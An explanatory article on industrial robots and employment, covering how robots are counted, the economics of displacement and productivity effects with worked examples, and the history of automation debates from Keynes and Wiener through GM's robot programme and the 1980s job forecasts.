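# Industrial and humanoid robots, employment, and the debate over abundance and joblessness

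## How robots are counted and how they can raise or lower employment

An industrial robot is a programmable machine, usually a jointed arm, that welds, paints, lifts or assembles things in a factory. The first one started work in 1961, and by 2025 the world's factories had about five million. For most of that time people have argued over whether robots would bring everyone cheaper goods, higher incomes and less drudgery, or eliminate many jobs, lower wages and leave the gains to whoever owns the machines. The debate has intensified since companies began to build humanoid robots, which are roughly human in shape so that they can work in places and with tools built for people.

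To judge either version, a reader needs to know how many robots there are and how they can put people out of work or create jobs.

### What counts as a robot

Most published counts come from the International Federation of Robotics, a trade body whose members include the large robot makers. International Federation of Robotics (2026) uses the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) definition of an industrial robot: an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator programmable in three or more axes". An axis is an independent direction of movement, such as turning at the base or bending at an elbow. Because a robot must be "reprogrammable" and "multipurpose", the definition excludes machines built for a single motion. A bottle-capping machine doesn't count, even if it replaced people who capped bottles by hand. Cash machines and software don't count either,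 so a count of industrial robots covers only one kind of automation.

ISO defines a service robot as one that "performs useful tasks for humans or equipment", at home or at work. Professional service robots include the wheeled machines that carry goods around warehouses. Suppliers shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, 24% more than a year earlier, and 117,000 of them were for transport and logistics. "Humanoid" describes a robot's shape rather than its use, so humanoids can fall into more than one of ISO's categories.

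### Installations, stock and density

The International Federation of Robotics collects its figures from nearly all suppliers of industrial robots, either directly or through national associations. Installations are the robots that go into use in a given year. The operational stock is the number in use at a given date, which the federation estimates for the end of each year. The stock figure is less certain because suppliers know how many robots they have sold but not always when customers scrap them.

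According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), which summarises the *World Robotics 2026* report, the number of robots in factories worldwide grew by 9% in 2025 to a record 5 million, more than double the number seven years before. Factories installed more than 600,000 robots that year. China installed 354,000 of them, or 59%. The United States was second with almost 38,500, just ahead of Japan with 36,219. The federation expects installations to reach 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029.

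Annual installations are easy to confuse with the stock of robots in use. *World Robotics 2025* (Müller, 2025) put the stock at 4,663,773 at the end of 2024. Growth of 9% from that level adds about 420,000 robots, but factories installed some 600,000. By the federation's estimates, therefore, roughly 180,000 old robots went out of use during the year, and nearly a third of the new ones only replaced them.

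Neither number allows a fair comparison between a large country and a small one, so the federation uses robot density, the number of robots in use per 10,000 employees, usually in manufacturing. The case of China shows how much density can depend on the number of employees.

| Year of the data | Employment figures | China's robots per 10,000 employees | World rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | old | 470 | 3rd |
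| 2024 | old | 567 | 3rd |
| 2024 | new | 166 | 22nd |
| 2025 | new | 193 | 19th |

The federation's *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* (2024) reported that China had just overtaken Germany and Japan in robot density. After China's National Bureau of Statistics issued new employment data, the federation's *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia and Americas* put China at 166 robots per 10,000 workers, little more than a third of the German level. The revision left the robot count unchanged. China had about 2.03 million robots in 2024, or 43.5% of the world's stock. A density of 567 per 10,000 implies a workforce of about 36 million, close to the 37 million that International Federation of Robotics (2024) had cited for the year before, while a density of 166 implies about 122 million. The same correction lowered the world average for 2024 from 177 to 132.

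The change affects China's rank much more than its growth in robot density, which was about 21% between 2023 and 2024 on the old figures and 17% on the new ones. Evertiq's *Bara fyra länder har mer robotiserad industri än Sverige* (2026) reports the most recent ranking, in which China's density is 193 and the world average is 152.

South Korea leads the table, but its robot density fell from 1,220 in the 2024 data to 1,066 in the 2025 data, even though its factories installed 30,000 robots in 2025. If the workforce had not changed, that fall would mean Korean firms had scrapped around 80,000 robots in twelve months, a fifth of their stock. A different employment figure is the more likely explanation. Small changes in density or ranking therefore deserve little weight until one has checked the employment figures used to calculate them.

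### When a firm replaces a worker with a machine

A firm automates a task when the machine costs less per unit of output than the worker. In an invented example, a worker costs $25 an hour and makes 100 parts an hour, so labour costs 25 cents a part. A robot makes only 60 parts an hour and costs $15,000 a year, including maintenance, power, programming and the purchase price spread over its life. A factory that runs the robot for 4,000 hours a year would buy it, because it gets 240,000 parts at about 6 cents each, but a small workshop with orders for 30,000 parts a year would keep the worker, because the robot would cost it 50 cents a part.

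The robot in this example is slower than the person but is still the better choice because it runs for long hours. Higher wages make firms more likely to choose the robot, as do cheaper programming and installation, which the International Federation of Robotics expects to open up new uses and new groups of customers. Firms also buy robots because they cannot find staff or because the work is dangerous. These reasons largely fit the same rule, since a firm would have to pay much more to fill a job that nobody will take at the going wage.

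The rule applies to tasks, and most jobs involve several. A welder also reads drawings, fetches parts and notices when something goes wrong. If a robot takes over the welding, the firm may divide the remaining tasks among fewer people or keep everyone and produce more.

### Three effects on the demand for labour

Economists divide the ways robots affect employment into three effects, and the International Federation of Robotics' *The Impact of Robots* (2026) describes them much as academic economists do. The displacement effect is the fall in demand for labour when machines take over tasks that people did. The productivity effect raises demand for labour, because cheaper production lowers prices and customers then buy more of the product or spend what they save on something else, which somebody has to make. The reinstatement effect is the rise in demand for labour when new tasks appear that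 people do better than machines. These tasks include robot maintenance, but they can also arise in occupations and products unrelated to robots.

The federation argues that the net effect favours workers. It cites a net gain of more than 10 million jobs in the European Union between 1999 and 2010, but that figure covers automation in general, not just robots. Robot makers have an interest in concluding that workers gain, and this conclusion does not follow from the definitions, since the three effects can add up to a gain or a loss. As Brown reports in *A new study measures the actual impact of robots on jobs*, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that displacement outweighed the gains from productivity in the United States. Acemoglu thinks most people will share in the benefit of automation only if other new technology creates jobs alongside it, but he does not conclude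 that firms should avoid robots.

The cost rule helps to explain why the balance varies. Suppose the robot in the earlier example made parts for 24 cents instead of 6. The firm would still buy it and the worker would still lose the task, but the price could fall by only a cent. Displacement would be just as large, with almost no productivity effect. Robots that barely save money are therefore the most worrying for employment, since those that cut costs deeply at least leave customers with a good deal of money to spend elsewhere.

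### One plant, worked through

A plant that installs a robot can keep all its staff busy if a lower price raises sales enough. Suppose 100 people make 1,000 units a year, and a robot cuts the labour in each unit by 20%, so that 80 people can make the same number. If the plant lowers its price by 10%, it has to sell 1,250 units, or 25% more, to keep all 100 people busy.

Economists measure how strongly customers respond to price by the elasticity of demand, here the percentage rise in sales for each 1% fall in price. If a 10% price cut raises sales by 25%, the elasticity is 2.5, a very strong response.

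| Elasticity of demand | Units sold | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 1,050 | 84 |
| 1 | 1,100 | 88 |
| 2 | 1,200 | 96 |
| 2.5 | 1,250 | 100 |
| 3 | 1,300 | 104 |

With an elasticity of 1, customers buy more of the product but spend about as much on it as before, and employment at the plant falls by 12 jobs to 88.

The calculation works for any plant. If the robot saves a fraction *s* of the labour in each unit, sales have to rise by *s*/(1 − *s*) to keep everyone employed. Divide that by the fractional price cut *p* and the result is the elasticity at which no jobs disappear:

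break-even elasticity = [*s*/(1 − *s*)] ÷ *p*

With *s* at 0.2 and *p* at 0.1, this gives 0.25 ÷ 0.1 = 2.5. (The formula uses simple percentages. If elasticity stays constant all along the demand curve, the break-even point is about 2.1.)

The effect on employment depends as much on the size of the price cut as on how strongly customers respond to it. If wages make up half the cost of a product, a 20% saving in labour lowers the total by only 10%, before counting the cost of the robot, so the price cut in the example is generous. If the firm keeps half the saving as profit and cuts the price by 5%, the break-even elasticity doubles to 5. Demand for few products is that responsive. Demand may respond strongly while a product is new and expensive, because each price cut brings in people who could not afford it before. Once most households own one, a price cut produces fewer extra sales.

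### The labour share

The labour share, the part of national or industry income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital, is another measure of how workers fare, and it can move differently from employment. Suppose the same plant used to sell each unit for $100, $50 of which went to wages, ignoring materials. After the robot arrives, the price is $90, and $40 goes to wages. The workers' share falls from 50% to about 44%, whether the plant sells 1,100 units or 1,250. All 100 people can keep their jobs at the same pay and still receive a smaller share of the plant's income. Their wages would have to rise by 12.5% to restore their share to 50%.

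The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026), which publishes the official American figures, defines an economy's labour share as the percentage of output that goes to workers. In American business outside farming, the share fell from 65% in the early 1950s to 54.1% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of a job-search site. The bureau's *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026) reports a new low, though some of the drop since the previous quarter probably comes from revised data. Robots may have contributed to the long decline, but these figures cannot establish that. They cover shops, offices and restaurants as well as factories, and other factors, such as foreign competition or firms with more power to set prices, could also have lowered the share.

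### Why the plant, the industry and the country can differ

Suppose the plant in the example now has a rival of the same size, with 100 people making 1,000 units, that buys no robot and keeps its old price. Some of the rival's customers switch, and the plant with the robot now sells 1,400 units while the rival sells 700. At its new rate of labour per unit, the first plant needs 112 people, and the rival needs 70. The first plant has hired 12 people and the rival has let 30 go, so together they employ 182 people, down from 200.

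The industry as a whole has lost 18 jobs, but someone who studied only the first plant would conclude that robots create jobs. Comparing the two plants would make robots look even better for employment, because the rival's losses would widen the gap. Brown describes a study by Acemoglu and co-authors that found a similar pattern in French manufacturing. Firms that added robots became more productive and more profitable, while employment across their industries fell as robot use increased.

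Job losses at a factory can cause further losses in the surrounding town or region. People who lose a factory wage spend less in local shops. They also look for other work nearby, and according to Acemoglu they take jobs from people who earned less than they did. Most of the benefit goes outside the area, because customers all over the country pay the lower price and the profits go to shareholders who may live anywhere.

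Local estimates tend to capture more of the harm from robots than of the benefit. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that each additional robot in the United States between 1990 and 2007 reduced employment by about six people in the surrounding area, but by 3.3 in the country as a whole. The national figure is smaller because some benefits, chiefly cheaper goods and income from capital, spread to other places. They based the local figure on comparisons between areas that gained more robots and areas that gained fewer. The national figure is less certain because they also had to assume how far the benefits spread. Results at different levels can both be correct, since employment can grow at a firm while it falls across the region.

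### The idea that there is only so much work

The amount of work in an economy depends on what people want and can pay for, and cheaper production changes both. A family that spends less on a washing machine has money left for a restaurant meal or a music teacher, so other employers can take people on even if the plant in the example never restores its lost jobs. A common argument for mass unemployment is that if robots do half the work, only half is left for people. Economists call this the lump-of-labour fallacy because it assumes that the amount of work is fixed.

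But the fallacy is about the amount of work. Exposing it does not show that the new work will be near the old factory, suit the people who lost their jobs, or pay as well.

The cost rule also limits pay. The worker in the earlier example finished 100 parts an hour for $25. Once a robot makes the same parts for about 6 cents each, a firm with enough orders to keep the robot busy will pay a person no more than about $6 an hour to make them. That worker is better off elsewhere, provided that people can still do some other task more cheaply than machines at a decent wage. The arrival of such tasks is called the reinstatement effect, and it has no guaranteed size or speed. If machines could also do the new tasks cheaply, pay for those tasks would be limited in the same way. For this reason, models of full automation, in which machines can do every economically useful task, are more informative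 about wages than about the number of jobs.

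## 1950 to 1966: the first debate over automation and the first factory robot

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the British economist John Maynard Keynes made the two forecasts that people still make about robots. He expected the standard of living in advanced countries to be four to eight times as high within a century, and he dreaded what would happen when people no longer had to work. Keynes had presented the essay to small societies at Winchester and Cambridge in 1928, before the economy slumped, and he published it in October 1930.

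Keynes's forecast of plenty relied mostly on compound growth. An eightfold rise in a hundred years takes growth of only 2.1% a year, and a fourfold rise takes 1.4%. Keynes thought technical efficiency was already improving by more than 1% a year. He blamed some of the joblessness of the time on "technological unemployment", which arises when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it, but he thought this was a "temporary phase of maladjustment". For the longer run, he suggested a fifteen-hour week to share out the remaining work.

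His fear depended on the claim that people might soon satisfy their absolute needs, which we feel whatever our neighbours have, and turn their energies elsewhere. He accepted that relative needs, which we feel only because satisfying them lifts us above other people, may have no limit. His evidence that people would use their freed energies badly came from a small and odd sample: rich people without duties or ties, most of whom he thought had "failed disastrously", and well-off wives who had nervous breakdowns. Researchers have since studied life without paid work more directly.

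### Wiener, Diebold and Arendt

In 1949 Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote to Walter Reuther, president of the American car workers' union, the United Automobile Workers. Keynes had written about growth in general, but Wiener's letter, *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther*, described a particular machine, a computer that would control factory machinery and check the results with "sense organs" of its own. Engineers could give it a new job by supplying new instructions on tape. Wiener expected this to lead to "the factory without employees", and thought the unemployment would be disastrous under the existing industrial system.

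In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), which Language Log quotes, Norbert Wiener guessed that the new tools would take ten to twenty years to become established. The resulting unemployment, he wrote, would make the depression of the 1930s seem "a pleasant joke". Time's *Come the Revolution* reported his view that a third world war would bring the crisis sooner, because factories would install machines to replace men who had gone to fight and keep them after the war.

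Wiener reasoned that an automatic machine is the economic equivalent of a slave, so anyone who competes with it must accept a slave's terms. This is a harsher version of the cost rule for robots, that once a machine can do a task cheaply, nobody will pay a person much more to do it. In a passage in Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, Wiener called "competition" the key word and granted that it might be good for humanity if machines took such work away. Low pay for one kind of task leads to mass unemployment only if displaced people can't find other tasks or nobody has the money to pay them for those tasks. Most of the debate in the 1960s was about whether either condition held.

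John Diebold, a young management consultant, looked at similar machines and was far more optimistic. His book *Automation* (1952) helped popularize the word. He expected machines to take over monotonous work and leave people with more interesting jobs, such as designing and maintaining the equipment. He also thought extensive automation would take time, because firms would first have to redesign their products and processes.

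In October 1955 a subcommittee of the US Congress heard from Diebold, Reuther and several industrialists. Reuther did not oppose the machines, but wanted workers to get enough of the gains to buy what the factories made. His union expected one man to do the work of at least five, according to a socialist journal of the period in the Marxists Internet Archive. The journal supported this with the example of an automatic machining unit at Nash Motors that had cut labour hours by 80%, and also quoted a Ford spokesman who put the reduction in direct labour at 25 to 30%. A single machine can save a far larger share of labour than the plant as a whole, and forecasters in the following decade often took their figures from single machines. The subcommittee recommended no special legislation and relied on a prosperous economy instead.

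The political philosopher Hannah Arendt wrote in *The Human Condition* (1958) that automation might produce "a society of laborers without labor", a problem that prosperity could not fix. She argued that modern societies had come to value people almost entirely as workers and had forgotten the higher activities that would make freedom from work worth having. Neither she nor Keynes, who had shared some of this fear, offered a way to measure the problem. Keynes, though, felt sure that people would learn to use their leisure better with experience.

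### The Unimate

In 1954, the American inventor George Devol applied for a patent on a machine that could pick up and put down objects according to a stored program. He received the patent in 1961. By then he had partnered with Joseph Engelberger, an engineer and businessman whose company, Unimation, built the machine and called it the Unimate. General Motors began using one in 1961 at a die-casting plant near Trenton, New Jersey.

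Die casting forces molten metal into a mould. The Unimate, a heavy hydraulic arm on a large base, lifted the hot part out of the casting machine and lowered it into a cooling bath. To program the robot, an operator moved the arm to each position and pressed a button to record that position. The Unimate stored the sequence on a magnetic drum and repeated it as long as needed. The operator could give it a different job by recording a new sequence.

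Factories already had programmed machine tools for shaping metal, such as the Milwaukee-Matic, which ran on instructions from punched paper tape, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Automation Anxiety* (2013). The Unimate did the work of a person's arm between machines. It replaced the worker who pulled out castings by hand, a hot job with a risk of burns. It couldn't see, so each casting had to be where it was programmed to reach. This was still far from Wiener's factory without employees, and robots remained far too rare in the 1960s to affect national employment. The debate of that decade was mostly about computers, automatic machine tools and farm machinery.

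### The argument of the Triple Revolution

American unemployment averaged about 3% at the end of the Korean War in 1953, and it was higher at the peak of each business cycle after that. In March 1964 a group of academics, activists and writers sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum blaming unemployment on "cybernation", their term for the combination of computers and automatic machines. The memorandum (Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, 1964) eventually had more than thirty signers, including the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Robert Heilbroner. The committee's name referred to revolutions in cybernation, nuclear weapons and human rights.

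The signers began with the fact that most people get their income from a job. A job both produces goods and gives somebody the money to buy them. If machines can produce almost without limit and need less and less human help, jobs are no longer needed for production, and people lose the income those jobs provided. They have to live on small welfare payments and buy little. Factories then leave equipment idle and lay off more people, although they could easily make enough for everyone. The signers concluded that the link between jobs and incomes was breaking, and they asked for an adequate income for every individual and family "as a matter of right". Many current proposals for a basic income rest on a similar argument.

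They expected a period of transition, for which they proposed training an extra 100,000 teachers a year, spending at least $2 billion a year on public works, and building up to a million new low-cost homes a year. They also wanted the government to use its licensing powers to regulate the speed of cybernation. Two of the signers, Robert Theobald and James Boggs, thought the job programmes were better suited to the old economy, because machines would also take most of the new conventional jobs.

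The signers gave three main pieces of evidence. Output per hour of work had grown by more than 3.5% a year from 1961 to 1963, well above the historical rate. Official unemployment was about 4 million, but that count leaves out anyone who has given up looking, and the signers put the number of people who wanted a job and had none at over 8 million. Of 4.3 million jobs created between 1957 and 1962, they credited only about 200,000 to private industry "through its own efforts".

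The signers' last figure is weaker than it looks because it seems to leave out anyone who built something for the government and anyone with a part-time job. Commentary's *Automation and the State* gives a breakdown for almost the same period: governments directly employed 46% of the additional workers, government purchases accounted for 19%, nonprofit institutions for 16% and part-time jobs from private demand for 14%. That leaves about 5%, or roughly 200,000 jobs. The breakdown is good evidence that private spending was weak, but little help in judging whether machines were the reason.

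The productivity figures had a similar problem. In *Statues of Daedalus* (1965), Michael Harrington, another signer, put growth in output per hour at 3.6% a year from 1960 to 1963, against 2% from 1909 to 1947. But there had been a recession in 1960, and output per hour usually jumps when an economy comes out of a recession, because firms that kept some idle staff can sell more without hiring. Harrington also reported that ten men could make as many engine blocks in 1964 as 400 had in 1954.

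The sociologist Daniel Bell answered such cases in The New York Review of Books in August 1965 with the saying "For example is no proof." He pointed out that productivity had grown fastest since the war in farming, at 5.7% a year from 1947 to 1959, compared with about 2.5% in manufacturing. In the federal government, where computers were most common, a survey of 1,325,000 employees found that computers had displaced 1,628 people over three years. No more than 2% of those displaced, about 33 people, had lost their jobs altogether. Bell admitted that this was partly because the government was expanding. The printing trade was not expanding, and printers faced the extinction of their entire craft.

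Some alarming estimates of job losses came from simple arithmetic. Chicago Booth's *Don't Fear Automation…Fear the Minimum Wage* quotes a U.S. president as saying that machines replaced about 1.8 million jobholders a year. That figure may simply be 3% of some 60 million workers. If output per hour rises by 3% a year, firms could make the same goods with 1.8 million fewer people, and that many jobs would be lost if customers bought no more than before.

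### Simon's case for rising wages

Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, gave a more theoretical reply in *The Shape of Automation* (1965). He asked what new machines do to wages if everyone who wants a job can find one. Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019) sets out his model, in which an economy makes a single good from labour and capital. The good sells for 1, and competition leaves no profit beyond the return on capital:

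*wa* + (1 + *r*)*b* = 1

Here *w* is the wage, *r* the interest rate, *a* the labour in each unit of output and *b* the capital that each unit uses up.

Suppose $100 of output takes 5 hours of work and $40 of capital, and interest is 10%. Capital costs $44 including interest, which leaves $56 for the workers, or $11.20 an hour. If a better machine cuts the capital needed to $36 and nothing else changes, the wage rises to $12.08. If it cuts the labour to 4.5 hours instead, the wage rises to $12.44. Either way the workers get the entire gain, because capital still earns 10% and competition between firms for workers pushes wages up.

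Simon saw one way for wages to fall. A new method might need only 2 hours of work but $65 of capital. At 10% interest it would raise the wage to $14.25, so firms would rush to adopt it. But if savers could not supply enough capital and interest rose to 22%, the wage would drop to $10.35, less than before the invention. The old method would pay even less at that rate, so firms would have no reason to go back. Simon thought a sharp rise in interest rates unlikely. In a 2019 comment on the Digitopoly article, the economist Ben Moll said that he, Łukasz Rachel and Pascual Restrepo were working on a model in which capital is harder to obtain and Simon's result does not hold.

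Heilbroner instead doubted that people could go on wanting more as their incomes grew. Simon expected average family income to reach $28,000 in 1966 dollars soon after 2000, and Heilbroner, in a review quoted in Technology Job Is No Excuse's *Automation Anxiety* (2013), extended the same growth to $112,000 by 2045. Simon replied in The New York Review of Books in May 1966 that human beings, "given a little advance warning", could think of reasonable ways to spend that much. He thought the real economic problems of the next two generations would be problems of scarcity. His own income forecast proved much too high, which strengthened that point. Adjusted for inflation, $28,000 in 1966 was about $174,000 in 2006, when the average American family's income was less than half that.

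### The 1966 Commission

Congress set up a commission on automation in August 1964. Its fourteen members included Bell, IBM's head Thomas Watson, and Reuther, whom Wiener had tried to warn fifteen years earlier. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books counted only two economists among them, one of whom was Robert Solow.

The National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, in *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), concluded that technology "eliminates jobs, not work". Its members rejected the idea of a coming "glut of productivity", but they also rejected complacency. They reasoned from a piece of accounting. If each worker produces more every year and the number of workers also grows, the country has to sell more every year just to keep the same proportion of them employed. Unemployment therefore falls only when

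growth of output > growth of output per hour + growth of the labour force − fall in hours worked

The Commission's figures for output and unemployment fit this well:

| Years | Growth of output per year | Unemployment at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 to 1953 | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| 1953 to 1960 | 2.4% | 5.6% |
| 1960 to 1965 | 4.6% | 4.1% |

The members calculated that another 0.4% of growth a year would have stopped unemployment from rising between 1953 and 1960. This implies that output had to grow by 2.8% a year. The labour force was growing by 1.5%, so output per worker can have grown by only about 1.3%. If machines had been replacing people unusually fast in those years, output per worker should have risen unusually fast too. (The Commission also wrote that productivity was rising faster than usual in the late 1950s, which is hard to square with its own sum.)

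To explain why output had grown slowly, the Commission relied on what happened after the government cut taxes in early 1964, because an accounting identity cannot show the cause. Unemployment fell from 5.4% to about 4% in two years, while firms kept automating.

The members also used the tax cut to test a popular rival theory, which held that new technology had made uneducated workers unemployable. They pictured the labour market as a queue in which employers start with the most attractive applicants and go further back only when they need more people. If the theory was right, extra spending should have helped graduates but not the least educated workers. But in 1965 unemployment fell from 7.6% to 5.9% among workers with eight years of schooling or less, and from 1.5% to 1.4% among college graduates.

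The Commission did not think the market would provide for everyone. Farm employment had fallen from 8.2 million to 4.8 million between 1947 and 1964, because output per hour rose much faster than the amount of food people bought. Many of those who left, a large number of them Black Americans from the rural South, moved from rural poverty to urban ghettos. The Commission proposed that the government become the employer of last resort, beginning with about 500,000 public jobs at a cost of perhaps $2 billion. It also asked Congress to study a negative income tax, under which households below a set income would receive money from the government instead of paying tax. Existing welfare payments typically fell by a dollar for every dollar a family earned. Under a negative income tax, payments would fall by less, so working would still raise a family's income.

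Both sides of the argument recommended an income floor. "The Triple Revolution" called for one on the grounds that jobs were disappearing. The Commission wanted one for people who could not work, and because higher productivity had made it affordable.

### How the forecasts turned out

Wiener's ten to twenty years ended in 1970. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, average unemployment in 1969 was 3.5%, down from 5.2% in 1964, and the number of people with civilian jobs had risen from 69.3 million to 77.9 million. Manufacturing employment had grown by about a sixth. The Triple Revolution had warned that the unemployment rate could look good merely because people had stopped looking for work, but the share of people aged 16 and over with a civilian job also rose, from 55.7% to 58%, mainly because more women took paid work. The Triple Revolution had also said that Black unemployment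 could not be expected to fall much. The rate for non-white workers fell from 9.6% to 6.4%, still about twice the white rate.

Productivity grew more slowly after 1966 than in the years that had alarmed the signers, and it hardly grew at all in 1969. Bell later wrote, in a passage quoted in Akarinohon's *The Triple Revolution*, that the cybernetic revolution "quickly proved to be illusory".

Strong demand probably explains most of the fall in unemployment, but the tax cut was not the only source of that demand. Spending on the Vietnam War rose quickly from 1965, and the war also took young men out of the civilian labour force. The armed forces grew by about three quarters of a million between 1964 and 1969. Even if all those men would otherwise have been unemployed, the unemployment rate in 1969 would have been about 4.4%, still well below the 1964 rate. It is harder to say what would have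 happened without the war spending. The Commission itself warned that output would have to grow by more than 4% a year to stop unemployment from rising, a pace the country had seldom kept up for long.

The result is good evidence against the claim that the machines of the 1960s were making full employment impossible. It is much weaker evidence about more capable machines, because extra spending creates jobs only if employers need more people to meet the demand, as they did in the 1960s. Bell cited a Labor Department study of the 36 largest industries, which found that only 14 could possibly use computers to control production in the coming decade, and eight of those were already highly mechanised.

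In a description printed in The New York Review of Books, Bell called Simon a technological radical and an economic conservative. Simon predicted rising wages, and in the same book he forecast that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Machines still could not do that after twenty years, so his prediction about wages was never tested under the conditions he had in mind.

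*Learning (more) from horse employment history* points out that canals and railways left horses with plenty to do, but tractors and motor vehicles eventually replaced them in almost every role. By 1960 the United States had 85% fewer horses than at the peak. Simon had considered this case and thought people were different, because breeders stop producing horses when demand falls, while the supply of human labour doesn't depend on the market like that. This difference explains why the number of horses fell, but it doesn't guarantee people a good wage. In Simon's equation, workers receive the gains from better machines because every method of production still needs some labour, as every factory of the 1960s did.

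## 1970 to 1992: robots in car plants and the Japanese record

Robots spread slowly after General Motors (GM) installed the first Unimate in 1961. American factories had only about 7,000 robots at the end of 1982, according to *Human Resource Implications of Robotics* (Hunt and Hunt, 1983), a study from the Upjohn Institute, an employment research centre in Michigan. The car industry used the most, mainly for welding.

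### Why welding and painting came first

A spot weld joins sheets of metal by squeezing and heating them at a small point, and a car body needs thousands. Like the first Unimate, a welding robot repeated its recorded movements without sensing the parts, so it failed whenever a part was the wrong size or out of place. That rarely mattered on a body line, which handled only a few types of body and held each one in exactly the same position. Robots were no faster than human welders, but they didn't tire. Painting also suited robots because they could repeat the path of a spray gun, use less paint than a person and spare people the fumes.

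High wages also made robots attractive to car makers. Hunt and Hunt cite the robotics consultant William Tanner and a co-author, who put the cost of installing one robot to load a machine at $125,000. The robot accounted for $55,000, and the rest paid for conveyors, controls, safety barriers, training and lost production during the start-up. Firms typically wanted to recover this cost within two or three years. If the robot replaced one worker on each of two shifts, it had to save roughly $21,000 to $31,000 a year per worker, not counting its running costs.

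Assembly was much harder for robots. When a hose bends or a screw goes in crooked, a person feels the mistake and corrects it. An assembly robot might have to put together 8 to 16 parts perfectly for 14 hours a day, and in 1983 nobody had conclusively shown that robots with simple vision could do this in a factory. Electronics was a partial exception. Japanese manufacturers used many robots to place components on circuit boards, where the parts are small and stiff and the arm moves mostly in a flat plane.

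### General Motors and Hamtramck

GM expected robots to master assembly within the decade. Hunt and Hunt reproduce its plans from 1982:

| Use | Robots in 1980 | Planned for 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Welding | 138 | 2,700 |
| Painting | 47 | 1,500 |
| Assembly | 17 | 5,000 |
| Loading machines | 68 | 4,000 |
| Moving parts | 32 | 800 |
| Total | 302 | 14,000 |

The robots were part of an investment programme under Roger Smith, who became chairman in 1981. Estimates of GM's capital spending in the 1980s run from about $40 billion to $90 billion, depending on which years and what spending they include. The robots can't have cost nearly that much, though people sometimes quote these sums as their price. Tanner's figures imply $125,000 for a robot working alone and about $208,000 for each robot in a large welding system. Even if GM had bought all 14,000, they would have cost between $1.8 billion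 and $2.9 billion, including the equipment around them. Most of the money must have gone on new models, buildings and other machinery.

GM's Detroit-Hamtramck plant opened in 1985 to build large luxury cars and had about 260 robots. Newspapers reported that some of them sprayed paint on each other or smashed windscreens, and for months the plant built only about half as many cars an hour as GM had planned. Robots that worked well alone were much harder to run together. Suppose 260 machines each work 99.9% of the time, in a line with no reserve of parts between them, so that the whole line stops whenever one machine does. If they stop at unrelated times, the line runs only 77% of the time. Real lines keep some parts in reserve, but machines in a new plant also tend to fail more often.

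### The comparison with NUMMI

GM was trying a different approach in Fremont, California, where it had closed a plant with poor quality and high absenteeism in 1982. The plant reopened in 1984 as New United Motor Manufacturing, Inc. (NUMMI), a joint venture that Toyota managed. NUMMI rehired many of the plant's former workers, kept their union and used less automation than Hamtramck. Toyota's managers organised workers into small teams, asked them to help write the standard instructions for each job, and let anyone stop the line to deal with a fault. They also promised not to lay workers off unless the company's survival was at risk, so workers could suggest ways to save labour without losing their jobs.

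In *The Machine That Changed the World* (1990), James Womack, Daniel Jones and Daniel Roos reported that NUMMI needed 19 hours of assembly work per car, compared with 16 at Toyota's Takaoka plant in Japan and 31 at GM's plant in Framingham, Massachusetts, which also produced about three times as many defects. This comparison supports Toyota's methods, but it isn't evidence against robots because Framingham was an ordinary GM plant, not a highly automated one.

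Their survey of assembly plants around the world found that differences in automation accounted for roughly a third of the differences in productivity. The most automated plant, which was in Europe, had automated nearly half of its assembly steps, yet it needed about 70% more labour than the most efficient plant, which had automated only about a third. Robots helped, but companies that bought them without reorganising the work gained much less.

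The comparison between NUMMI and Hamtramck is imperfect. NUMMI built a small car that was easier to assemble than Hamtramck's luxury models, and many of its workers had a strong reason to cooperate because they had already lost their jobs once. Still, the gap is large. A plant that goes from 31 hours per car to 19 needs 39% fewer people to make the same number of cars, whereas Hunt and Hunt expected robots to displace at most 11% of the car industry's operatives and labourers by 1990. Better organisation could therefore displace more labour than robots.

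### Forecasting jobs lost and created by 1990

Some forecasts from the early 1980s were far more dramatic. Pat Choate, whom Hunt and Hunt quote, expected 10 to 15 million manufacturing workers and a similar number of service workers to lose their existing jobs to automation and foreign competition, many of them by the late 1980s. Other forecasters expected as many as 1.5 million robot technicians by 1990. Even optimists in the industry foresaw no more than 150,000 robots, so that forecast implied ten technicians for each robot.

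Hunt and Hunt began by estimating how many robots firms would buy. The number of computers in the United States had grown by about 25% a year in the 1960s and 1970s. The number of numerically controlled machine tools, which follow programmed instructions, had grown by only about 15% a year, and after 25 years they made up 3 to 4% of metal-cutting machine tools. Hunt and Hunt expected the number of robots to grow faster than either, at 30 to 40% a year, but thought a shortage of engineers and the high cost of installation would limit growth. They estimated that there would be 50,000 to 100,000 robots in 1990.

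From interviews with robot makers and users, they concluded that one robot replaced one worker per shift. They assumed two shifts, so each robot eliminated two jobs:

50,000 to 100,000 robots × 2 = 100,000 to 200,000 jobs eliminated

Hunt and Hunt expected robots to create 32,000 to 64,000 jobs directly, or about one for every three eliminated. More than half of the new jobs would be for engineers and technicians, while the lost jobs would be semi-skilled or unskilled. Painters in the car industry would lose the largest share of their jobs, 27 to 37%, followed by welders with 15 to 20%. Hunt and Hunt did not expect many layoffs, because enough workers would leave voluntarily. They worried more about young people with little education, who would find that factories had stopped hiring.

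For comparison, they calculated that ordinary productivity growth of 2.1% a year would eliminate 4.6 million of 20.5 million manufacturing jobs by 1990 if factories produced no more than before. Robots would eliminate only 2 to 4% as many. Both calculations leave out the productivity effect, so neither is a forecast of unemployment.

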